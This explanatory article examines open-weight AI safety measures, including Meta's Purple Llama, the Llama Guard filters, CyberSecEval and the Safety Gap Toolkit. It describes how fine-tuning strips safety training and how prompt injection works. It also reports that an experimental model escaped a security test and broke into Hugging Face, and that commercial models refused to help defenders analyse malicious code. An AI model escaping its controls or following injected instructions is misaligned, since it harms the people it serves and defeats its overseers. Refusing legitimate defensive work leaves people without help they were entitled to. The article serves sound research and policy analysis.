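# Safety toolkits and coalitions from open-weight AI developers, and how safety researchers judged them

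## Open weights and the objection that safeguards can be removed

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and change. Meta, OpenAI, Google and most of the leading Chinese developers have published such models, and safety researchers keep objecting that anyone who has the parameters can remove the developer's safeguards. Developers began to respond in December 2023, when Meta released a set of free safety tools called Purple Llama. Since then they have offered filters, safety tests, industry coalitions, safeguards that are harder to remove and staged releases. How good these responses are depends largely on which users one is worried about, and that in turn depends on what a download contains.

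### What a download contains

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful text, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes the weights as the part of a model that captures what it has learned. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without asking permission, and their data stays on their own machines. They can also train the model further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning, to make it better at legal drafting or a minority language, for example.

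Many people call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with everything needed to rebuild it, but most developers of open-weight models keep their training data and code private. Many also attach a licence that forbids certain uses. These licences offer weak protection. Özcan and her co-authors cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though Meta's terms prohibited it.

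Developers also cannot recall a model's weights once they have published them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that a hosting platform such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users. People who already have copies can still keep them or post them elsewhere. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can fix a flaw for every customer at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it.

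### Four places for a safeguard

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm, and there are four main places to put one.

The earliest safeguard is filtering the training data. If a developer removes hazardous material before training, with virology papers the usual example, the model never learns it. This is hard to do well because the datasets are enormous, filters make mistakes, and the same paper may help both a vaccine researcher and a poisoner. Bengio and colleagues find that filtering works better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

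The next safeguard is refusal training. After the main training, developers reward the model for good answers and for refusing harmful requests, and they train it against known tricks for getting around refusals. This makes the model less likely to provide harmful information, but the model still contains it.

A filter is a program, separate from the main model, that checks what users type and what the model writes, and blocks anything it classifies as harmful. The filter is often a smaller AI model, called a guard model.

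Finally, a provider that runs the model on its own servers can monitor how its customers use it. It can close an account that asks forty odd questions about toxins in a week, a pattern that may be significant even though a single such question would mean little.

The only safeguards contained in a model's weights are the effects of filtering its training data and the refusals it was trained to give. A developer can also publish a filter, but it is a separate file that the recipient may or may not run. The developer cannot monitor a person who runs the model at home, because that person has no account to watch.

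Three kinds of user are relevant here. The first is a firm that builds a product on a downloaded model and means no harm but gives safety little thought. The second is a hostile customer of someone else's product, who can type into it but cannot change the underlying model. The third is a hostile person who has downloaded the weights.

| Safeguard | Does it travel with the download? | Careless deployer | Hostile customer of a product | Hostile downloader |
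|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Yes, through the weights | Restrains | Restrains | Restrains in part: they must teach the model what it never learned |
| Trained-in refusals | Yes, through the weights | Restrain, unless the firm's own fine-tuning weakens them | Restrain in part: some tricks still work | Do not restrain |
| Filter around the model | Only as an optional extra | Restrains if the firm switches it on | Restrains in part, if the firm runs it | Does not restrain |
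| Monitoring of accounts | No | Restrains only if the firm rents the model from a host that monitors | Restrains if the firm or its host watches customers | Does not restrain |

The weakening in the first column happens by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safety training through ordinary fine-tuning, and standard tests often failed to detect the damage. The "if" in the lower rows matters in practice because many people use open-weight models without downloading them. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where seven of the ten models that customers used most in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight. A company that hosts such a model can choose to restore the filter and monitoring that the download lacks.

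### The objection and the general reply

The critics base their objection on the table's last column. The people who might use a model to build a weapon or break into a hospital's network are the ones most likely to want a copy that nobody watches, and nearly every safeguard in the table fails against them. They can choose not to run a filter, and they can cheaply undo a model's trained refusals with further training. One skilled person can do that work once and pass the altered model on to less skilled people. If the developer later learns that the model was more dangerous than it had thought, it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. On this view, a developer should judge a release by what the model can do after a hostile expert has modified it, even if the developer also publishes a free filter.

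CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* says that a closed provider can ban the accounts of people who misuse its model, while nobody oversees downloaded models. It quotes the computer scientist Justin Cappos, who calls the safeguards on open models "effectively meaningless". The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes the same loss of control in more measured terms. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, lists what a developer permanently loses on release: the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses come to light, control who has access, and withdraw the model.

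The developers generally reply that openness lets more people look for flaws and fix them. This argument has some merit. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model far more closely than one they reach only through a company's website, and some safety research, including some by AISI's own staff, is impossible without the weights. Open weights also help defenders. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face. According to Hall, Hugging Face first used commercial American models to investigate, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions. Hugging Face then used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse it.

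As with open-source software, many people can look for flaws in an open-weight model, but the analogy fails when it comes to fixing them. Someone who runs a web server wants the security patch, whereas someone who downloaded a model to misuse it doesn't want the safer version, and nobody can make them install it. The reply is therefore strong for the first two users in the table and weak for the third. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar disagreement over defence. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

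Another reply is that safeguards can also be removed from some closed models. Several companies let customers fine-tune closed models on the company's servers. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues used fine-tuning to undo the safety training of an open-weight Llama model and of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, the latter for less than 20 cents through OpenAI's service. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, concludes that restricting downloads blocks one way to exploit this weakness but doesn't fix it.

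He is right that keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee safety. But a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the examples a customer submits, test the resulting model and shut the service down, while a developer that releases a model for download can do none of these. His other argument seems harder to dismiss. He says that if governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, users will move to foreign providers and informal channels with even less oversight. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a related point to Hall, that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable ones from malicious people elsewhere.

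### Marginal risk

Stoica's point leads to the measure that both sides use, marginal risk. This is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not

A model that explains only what library books already explain has a marginal risk near zero, even if its answers look alarming. Marginal risk is a sensible concept, and it keeps people from blaming a model for dangers that existed before it.

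One weakness of judging each release by the risk it adds is that small increases add up, as Bengio and colleagues warn. In an invented example, ten releases each raise the chance of some disaster by 5 per cent relative to its level just before. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution minor, but the chance ends up 63 per cent higher than at the start.

The other weakness is that the result depends on what the new model is compared with. A developer may say that its model does nothing that a closed model on the market cannot already do. But a malicious user of the closed model faces refusals, filters and account monitoring. The fairer comparison is with whatever that person could already use unmonitored, which will often be the previous best open-weight model. A release can therefore give malicious users much more unmonitored capability, even if closed models can already do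 the same things.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much it adds depends partly on how close open models are to the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. For each day, it took the strongest open model available and found the last date on which the leading model of any kind was not clearly better. The leading model did not count as clearly better if the open model came out ahead in as few as 5 per cent of statistical resamplings. When Epoch required the open model to have an outright higher score, the lag grew to six months.

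Even that may understate how far open models lag. Epoch notes that they tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune more for public ones, and that closed labs do not always release their best models. A 2026 LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but cautions that running open models through third-party hosts may degrade them and exaggerate the difference.

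For cyberattacks, the most immediate worry, AISI measured open-weight models' lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and on simulated company networks where an attack takes dozens of steps. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the networks it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, though AISI treats that comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, on short tasks that both models solved every time.

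It is unclear whether the gap is still closing. AISI cautioned that its result could not predict how soon open models would match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November, gives an estimate of up to nine months for Chinese models and blames tighter controls on chips and on copying from American systems. On general ability, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. These figures measure different things, but all are less than a year.

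AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before similar abilities circulate without the safeguards. Almost nothing in the table restrains a hostile downloader, which mattered little while open models were weak but matters more now. In late October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page carried a report that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

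## Purple Llama and the Llama Guard filters

Meta announced the Purple Llama project on 7 December 2023, when its open-weight Llama models had more than 100 million downloads. The project began with two free releases. Llama Guard is a model that checks what users type into a chatbot and what the chatbot writes back. CyberSecEval is a set of tests that measure how often a model writes insecure code or agrees to help with a cyberattack. The "purple" in the project's name comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system, a blue team defends it, and purple teaming combines the two.

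Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) says that developers cannot deal with the risks of AI "in a vacuum". Meta wanted to "level the playing field" by giving all developers the same tools, under licences that allow commercial use. The post names more than twenty partners, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon's AWS, Nvidia, IBM and the newly formed AI Alliance, but gives little detail about what most of them would contribute.

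Developers had no agreed way to measure a model's safety. In Axios' *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023), Joseph Spisak, a product director at Meta, says there is "no real ground truth" for evaluating these models and that developers need a community to standardise the work. Meta had already published a Responsible Use Guide with Llama 2, which advised developers to filter all of a model's inputs and outputs. Axios notes that critics thought the guide did too little about misuse of models already released. Llama Guard at least gave developers a tool for the filtering that the guide recommended.

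### How Llama Guard checks a message

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta made by further training the smallest version of Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, to sort text into safe and unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Llama Guard* that the tools websites already had for moderating comments suit chatbots badly because they apply one fixed policy, run only on the provider's servers, and treat a user's question and a chatbot's answer as the same kind of text.

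To check a message, the deployer's software sends Llama Guard a single block of text with four parts:

1. An instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's.
2. The policy, which is a numbered list of harm categories with a plain description of what each one forbids and allows.
3. The conversation so far, which may be one exchange or many.
4. The format in which Llama Guard must answer.

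The original policy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled drugs, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning, which covers crimes that the other five do not. Some of the descriptions are quite strict. For example, if a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply that doesn't point to health resources violates the policy, even if it is supportive.

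Llama Guard then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a second line with the codes of the categories that the text violates. The paper explains why the two checks are separate with an example in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is harmless, but the answer is criminal planning, so a deployer that checked only the question would let the answer through.

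Llama Guard's verdict also comes with a score. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, so the probability Llama Guard gives to "unsafe" as its first word measures how strongly it favors that verdict. If the probability is 0.6, a children's homework app that blocks anything above 0.3 would stop the message, while a tool for crime novelists that blocks only above 0.8 would let it pass.

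A deployer can also change the policy without any training by putting a different list of categories in the second part of the block. It can add two to four examples for each category to show what counts as a violation. This works because Meta trained the model to judge a text by the list it is given. In some training examples, Meta deleted categories the text did not violate and kept the verdict. In others, it deleted the categories the text did violate and changed the verdict to "safe". A deployer with enough labelled examples of its own can also fine-tune the filter.

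### The training set and the reported results

The training set was small. Meta's researchers started with a public collection of conversations from Anthropic, built for research on harmlessness, and kept only the first message of each. An internal Llama model wrote replies, some complying and some refusing, and Meta's in-house red team labelled each message and each reply. The researchers used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 pairs for training and the rest for testing.

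The categories varied widely in size. The set has 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 166 about weapons and 89 about suicide and self-harm, so the filter's reported score on self-harm prompts is based on about 22 harmful examples, a quarter of the 89.

Inan and colleagues measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of the filter's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful messages it catches. A lower threshold for flagging usually raises recall and reduces precision. The area under the curve summarises that trade-off across all thresholds, and a perfect filter scores 1. A filter that guessed at random would score about the same as the share of test messages that are harmful, which is 0.48 for Meta's own prompts.

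The main comparisons were with OpenAI's moderation service and with Perspective, a Google tool for spotting abusive comments:

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own set, user prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own set, model responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

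The first two rows favor Llama Guard because Meta's red team labelled both the training and test examples under the same policy, while the rival tools were built for different policies. OpenAI's service, for example, had no category for illegal weapons and scored 0.035 on those prompts. The other rows are more informative. OpenAI's set contains 1,680 prompts labelled under OpenAI's policy, and Llama Guard nearly matched OpenAI's tool on it when given a short description of that policy. Adding a few examples raised Llama Guard's score to 0.872, above OpenAI's.

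ToxicChat contains about 10,000 samples from real conversations between people and chatbots, and none of the three tools had been trained on it. Llama Guard scored highest, at 0.626, but this was far below its score on its own test set. Fine-tuning on ToxicChat improved its performance. With a fifth of the training examples, Llama Guard did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of them.

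The researchers fine-tuned the filter only on English examples, so they don't promise that it works in other languages. They also say it may misjudge a message that depends on facts it never learned. Because the filter is a language model, they warn that it can produce harmful text if somebody uses it as a chatbot.

### What error rates mean for a deployer

A filter with good test scores can still be wrong most of the times it raises a flag. In an invented example, a firm's chatbot receives 10,000 prompts, of which 1 per cent are harmful. The filter catches 90 per cent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others:

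- Of the 100 harmful prompts, it catches 90 and misses 10.
- Of the 9,900 harmless prompts, it flags 198.
- It raises 288 flags in total, and 90 ÷ 288 is about 31 per cent.

So more than two thirds of the people the filter stops have done nothing wrong. Harmless prompts are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the harmful prompts do.

Tests can hide this because they usually contain a much higher share of harmful material than ordinary traffic does. Nearly half of the prompts in Meta's set were unsafe. If half of the 10,000 prompts in the example were harmful, the same filter would flag 4,600, and 98 per cent of those flags would be correct. Deployers have to measure a filter on their own traffic to know how it will behave there.

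It can then raise the threshold, which annoys fewer customers but misses more harm, or send flagged messages to a slower, more careful check. Neither does much to stop someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of getting past the filter, someone who tried ten phrasings of a request would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but repeated attempts are why a firm that faces hostile customers needs to watch accounts as well as messages.

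### Prompt injection

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, complained early on that Purple Llama had skipped the most important security problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Developers had already been worrying about this for some time. For example, if someone uses an AI assistant to sort their email, a stranger can send them a message with instructions to forward the latest invoices to another address, and the assistant may follow them.

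Willison (2023), in *Announcing Purple Llama*, a blog post from the day after the launch, complained that Meta's materials mention prompt injection only once, in the Responsible Use Guide, and get it wrong. The guide describes it as an attempt to get around content restrictions, which is closer to jailbreaking, where users try to get a model to break its own rules. The difference matters for a filter because an injected request to forward some invoices violates none of Llama Guard's six categories. Willison thought prompt injection was far more important than either of the subjects CyberSecEval covers. He guessed that Meta had left it out because its researchers, like everyone else, had no idea how to fix it. He was more positive about Llama Guard, which he saw as an open alternative to OpenAI's moderation service.

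A version of the Llama Guard paper dated five days after Willison's post does mention prompt injection as something that might alter or bypass the filter itself.

In April 2025, Meta released Prompt Guard 2, two small models that screen for jailbreaking attempts. In May, *LlamaFirewall* (2025) described a larger package for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The package combines Prompt Guard 2 with two other components. One checks the agent's written reasoning for signs that someone has injected instructions or that the agent has drifted from its user's goal. The other, CodeShield, inspects the code that an agent writes and tries to stop insecure code before anyone uses it.

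Meta claims state-of-the-art performance for Prompt Guard 2 and calls the reasoning check experimental. It also concedes in the paper that no deterministic solution (one that works every time) exists, which largely confirms Willison's guess. The problem remained in August 2026. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the documentation for a newer open-weight model, reports that attacks succeeded 28.4 per cent of the time on a test of agents called Siren AgentDojo. The rate was 25.6 per cent for Google's comparable Gemma model and 40.3 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen.

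### Later versions and rival filters

Meta kept rebuilding Llama Guard on its newer models. Llama Guard 2 used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and one version of Llama Guard 3 had only a billion parameters, so it takes less computing power to run. Hugging Face (2025) announced Llama Guard 4 on 29 April 2025. The 12-billion-parameter model checks images as well as text. According to the *Llama Guard 4 Model Card*, Meta cut it down from Llama 4 Scout and trained it on a standard list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry body, instead of Meta's own list. Nvidia also distributes the model, and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes it as ready for commercial use.

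By then deployers had other free filters, including IBM's Granite Guardian family and Google's ShieldGemma. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard covers many languages, which addresses one of the original Llama Guard's weaknesses.

OpenAI takes the idea of a replaceable policy furthest. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that have no built-in policy. The deployer writes one, and the model reasons through it before reaching a verdict. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and a review site could use it to find fake reviews. The deployer can read the reasoning to see why the model flagged a message and then reword the policy. OpenAI, which developed the release with the safety-tools organisation ROOST, recommends the approach for new or subtle harms where a well-explained decision matters more than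 speed.

That flexibility makes the filters hard to compare. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper that introduces another filter, compared several of these models, but its researchers had to write a policy to test gpt-oss-safeguard, so a poor result for that model could reflect a poor policy. The researchers were also comparing these models with their own filter.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) offers a more independent comparison, based on a large dataset of safety policies from different fields. One of its tables scores filters from 0 to 1 on sixteen sets of material, with these averages:

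| Filter | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.077 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.482 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 0.440 |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion) | 0.000 |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 0.058 |
| Granite Guardian (3 billion) | 0.941 |
| Granite Guardian (5 billion) | 0.861 |

The table shows how differently the filters respond to the same material. It doesn't show how accurate they are or which is best, because a filter could catch all the harm by flagging everything, or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing, and be useless either way. Deployers can't treat the filters as interchangeable, or assume that a larger model from the same company will behave like a smaller one. The comparison dates from June 2025, before OpenAI released its filter, and there is still little independent evidence on the newer filters.

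### Why the filter binds only those who run it

Even a perfect filter would work only if the deployer chose to use it. Llama and Llama Guard are separate files, and the deployer writes the software that connects them. That software sends the user's message to the filter, passes it to the main model if the verdict is "safe", and sends the reply back through the filter before showing it to the user. The main model doesn't check that any of this has happened, so someone who downloads only that model gets a working chatbot with no filter, without having to disable anything.

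Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* centres its case against Meta on the fact that the "safety layer" the company advertised is an optional download. It cites an estimate that removing Llama 2's safety training costs $200, and notes that people can also download copies that others have already altered. When Meta's own researchers found that Llama 3 sometimes complied with malicious requests, they wrote that they expected deployers to add guardrails, an expectation Transformer calls wishful thinking.

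The altered copies are easy to find. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of "uncensored" versions of open-weight models on Hugging Face. A person who uses one of these without a filter has neither of the safeguards Meta's approach relies on.

Meta's expectation is more reasonable for the rest of its audience. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website doesn't want it to insult customers or explain how to launder money, so it has good reason to run a free filter that prevents some of this. The bank's customers can't switch the filter off, so it restrains them too, though it makes some errors. For businesses like this, Llama Guard is an improvement on a guide that told them to build a filter themselves.

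There are also good reasons to leave a filter optional. Hugging Face had trouble with commercial models when it investigated the attack on its systems, and a compulsory filter on an open-weight model might have caused the same trouble. A novelist or a doctor may need to discuss things that a general policy forbids. OpenAI writes that developers decide "how, if at all" to use its filter's conclusions.

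Some well-meaning people will skip the filter because it takes up memory. Meta designed Muse Glimmer to run on a home computer, where the smaller version needs about 17 gigabytes of a 24-gigabyte graphics card, or 20 with its optional components. Llama Guard 4, compressed to the same degree, would need at least another six, which barely fits alongside the basic model and doesn't fit if the optional components are included. A smaller filter would fit, but the user would have to know it exists and find it.

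### From Llama to Muse

Meta built Purple Llama around a policy of publishing its best models, but dropped that policy in April 2026 when it launched Muse Spark. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes Muse Spark as Meta's first model without open weights. Fortune (2026) observed that it was even more restricted than competitors' paid models, because Meta offered outside developers only a private preview. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

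Meta kept Muse Spark on its own servers, so users could not remove its filter. Meta credits the model's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtered training data, safety training and "system-level guardrails". The company's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that these measures and Meta's deployment safeguards together reduce catastrophic risks to an acceptable level "for release in Meta AI", the company's own assistant. That conclusion would not automatically apply to a downloadable version, because some of the safeguards would remain on Meta's servers.

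Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of a larger one. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls it Meta's first open-weight release since Llama 4, sixteen months earlier. It scored 35 on Artificial Analysis' index of model ability, against 57 for Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's closed flagship at the time. Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and change a model with few conditions. In The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg describes Meta as "a strong supporter of open source" and promises to release the weights of a larger Muse Spark model soon.

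Meta built Muse Glimmer's main safeguards into its weights by training it on examples of safe behaviour, penalising it for breaking safety policies, and teaching it to handle private information carefully. Meta also rated the model's risks as "moderate or lower" in three areas. For chemical and biological weapons, it tested the model and found it roughly level with others of its size. For cyberattacks and loss of control, it inferred the ratings from those of Muse Spark, a generally stronger model that had received the same ratings.

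The documentation "strongly" recommends that deployers add their own guardrails. The release files it lists include the weights, an image encoder and a component that speeds up text generation, but no filter. But Meta says it tested the model for common uses together with safeguards that filtered prompts and responses. Those results are therefore for a better-protected system than the one people get by downloading the listed files.

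The documentation still advises using a filter but doesn't name Llama Guard, which was closely tied to Meta's earlier models. It is unclear whether Meta still maintains Purple Llama. Llama Guard 4 appears to be the latest version, and Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page still offers it for download. Meta built it from a Llama model in 2025 and has since moved to the Muse family.

In October 2026 Meta released a much larger open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because people can modify open-weight models and run them independently, and that the model met the company's criteria for release. The extra training responds to the critics' objection more directly than another optional filter would. But a hostile downloader can try to undo it, so its value depends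 on how much harder it is to undo than a filter is to remove.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, says in TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. A newer model, Muse Wonder, therefore remains proprietary.

Muse Spark Open also has a more restrictive licence than Muse Glimmer. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the model as an online service. The requirement has a commercial purpose, but it also gives Meta some influence over large hosting companies, which can run filters and monitor accounts. Meta could require those safeguards in the agreement, but it would still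 have no such influence over someone who runs the model privately and ignores the licence.

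## Safety tests of open models, before and after modification

Developers can use CyberSecEval, the other half of Purple Llama's launch, to see how a model behaves before publishing it, and firms can use it to choose between models, but it doesn't restrain anyone. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) explain in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* how its two measures work, one for insecure code and the other for help with attacks.

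### How CyberSecEval scores a model

Insecure code matters because programmers accept many of coding assistants' suggestions. Programmers at Meta accepted 22 per cent of one assistant's suggestions.

To build these tests, Meta's researchers wrote a program called the Insecure Code Detector, which has 189 rules for detecting 50 kinds of weakness in eight programming languages. One well-known weakness in C is copying text into a fixed space without checking that it fits. The researchers ran the detector over a large body of open-source code and turned the insecure passages it found into tests. In some tests, the model is given the ten lines before the insecure passage and has to continue them. In others, it is given a plain-English request for code that does the same job.

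The detector then checks what the model wrote, which gives a simple score:

pass rate = answers with no insecure practice detected ÷ all answers

The researchers tested seven models from Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama families and OpenAI's GPT family. On average, the models wrote insecure code in 30 per cent of the tests. The most capable coding model, a Code Llama model with 34 billion parameters, passed only 75 per cent of the tests.

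The researchers labelled 50 answers in each language by hand and found that 96 per cent of the detector's flags were correct, but that it caught only 79 per cent of the insecure answers. If those rates hold for the whole benchmark, the models actually wrote insecure code about 36 per cent of the time (0.30 × 0.96 ÷ 0.79).

Models that scored higher on coding quality tended to do worse on security. Bhatt and colleagues speculate that a model that learns more from its training data also learns more of the insecure coding practices in it. This may be true, but their measure of quality probably exaggerates the pattern. They scored quality by how closely an answer matched the original code, which they had picked because it was insecure, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would get the top quality score and fail the security test.

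For the other measure, security professionals wrote fragments of requests for help with ten categories of attack from a standard industry catalogue. The researchers combined the fragments and had a Llama model reword them for variety, which gave 1,000 prompts. Each model answered every prompt three times. A program checked each answer for refusal wording, and if it found none, the researchers used two language models to determine whether the answer would help an attacker. The score is the share of all answers that would help an attacker, so lower is better.

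On average, the models helped with 53 per cent of the requests (the paper gives 52 per cent in one place). The Code Llama models helped more often than the Llama 2 models, perhaps because they were better at coding and had received less safety training. The models refused most often when asked about hiding on a hacked computer or running hostile code. They helped more often with finding and surveying the machines on a network.

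It's hard to say how bad that is, because administrators survey their own networks all the time and some of the prompts present the user as a security tester or a researcher. A model that refused every prompt would do well on this test but be useless to defenders, which was Hugging Face's complaint about commercial models after the attack on its systems. The tests also use only English prompts and single exchanges, and nobody checked whether a model's answers would add up to a working attack.

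Meta published two more versions of the suite by August 2024. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such benchmarks, calls it the longest-running of its kind and notes that each version added tests without replacing the old ones. The additions included tests for prompt injection, which Simon Willison had criticised Purple Llama for neglecting, and a test of whether a model can carry out an attack by itself. This last test measures ability, whereas the original suite mostly measured willingness.

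### A shared benchmark for the industry

CyberSecEval covers only cybersecurity, and Meta, which designed it, also makes some of the models it tests. In December 2024 MLCommons, the industry body whose list of hazards Meta used to train Llama Guard 4, released AILuminate, a broader benchmark that covers twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. Testers send a chatbot thousands of prompts that invite a harmful answer and use specialised models to assess the replies. The chatbot gets one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". MLCommons keeps some of the prompts private so that developers can't simply train their models to pass.

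A common grade helps a bank with no safety researchers choose between two chatbots. It also gives developers a reason to compete on safety, which is hard when each company reports results from its own tests.

But these tests are normally as-released, meaning that testers use the model exactly as its developer published it. That suits a bank, but it reveals very little about what a hostile downloader could do. A model can do well because it lacks the knowledge to help with a crime, or because it has that knowledge but refuses. Someone with the weights can remove the refusals, so two models with the same grade may differ greatly in how much they would then help that person.

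### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, give this difference a name and a definition:

safety gap = dangerous capability after modification − dangerous capability as released

The safety gap is different from marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. Suppose a new model completes 5 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks as released and 40 per cent after a hostile expert has modified it, while the best model already available completes 35 per cent when similarly modified. The new model's safety gap is 35 percentage points, but it adds only 5 points to what the expert could already do.

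| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gap | 40 − 5 | 35 points |
| Margin over the best existing model | 40 − 35 | 5 points |

The developer could truthfully say that its model fails 95 per cent of the dangerous tasks, and a critic could reply that a modified copy completes eight times as many as the original. Neither figure measures how much the release would change, which depends on the margin between the modified copy and the best existing model. If that existing model completed only 10 per cent of the tasks, the safety gap would still be 35 points, but the margin would be 30 and the case for release would be far weaker.

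The margin only makes sense if the developer treats both models the same way. If it compared its new model as released (5 per cent) with a modified version of an existing rival (35 per cent), the new model would look 30 points safer, when it is actually 5 points more dangerous.

A small safety gap is not good in itself. A model with no safeguards might complete 40 per cent of the tasks both before and after modification, a gap of zero. A model that had never learned the dangerous material might go from 3 per cent to 5 per cent, a slightly larger gap but a much better result. The score after modification is the one that matters for a hostile downloader, and the gap shows how far the as-released score understates it.

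### Why the gap widens with scale

Dombrowski and colleagues work at FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. Their toolkit is free software that removes a model's safeguards and tests the model before and after. They used it on Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

Ideally, they would have put realistic requests for help with weapons to each model and compared the answers with an expert's. They knew of no such test, and publishing one would itself be a risk. So they measured knowledge and willingness separately. For knowledge, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, which are harmless in themselves but test related expertise. For willingness, they generated 1,111 plainly dangerous questions, using Llama Guard to throw out the safe ones, and counted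 how often each model complied. Then they multiplied the two:

effective dangerous capability = share of knowledge questions answered correctly × share of dangerous requests complied with

In biology, the smallest Llama model answered about 55 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly and the largest about 85 per cent. Removing the safeguards hardly changed these scores, but it raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically less than 5 per cent to up to 95 per cent.

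Most of the released models therefore scored below 0.05, whatever their size. At 95 per cent compliance, the smallest model would score about 0.52 and the largest about 0.81. A developer that tested only the released versions would conclude that a 405-billion-parameter model was no more dangerous than one small enough to run on a phone.

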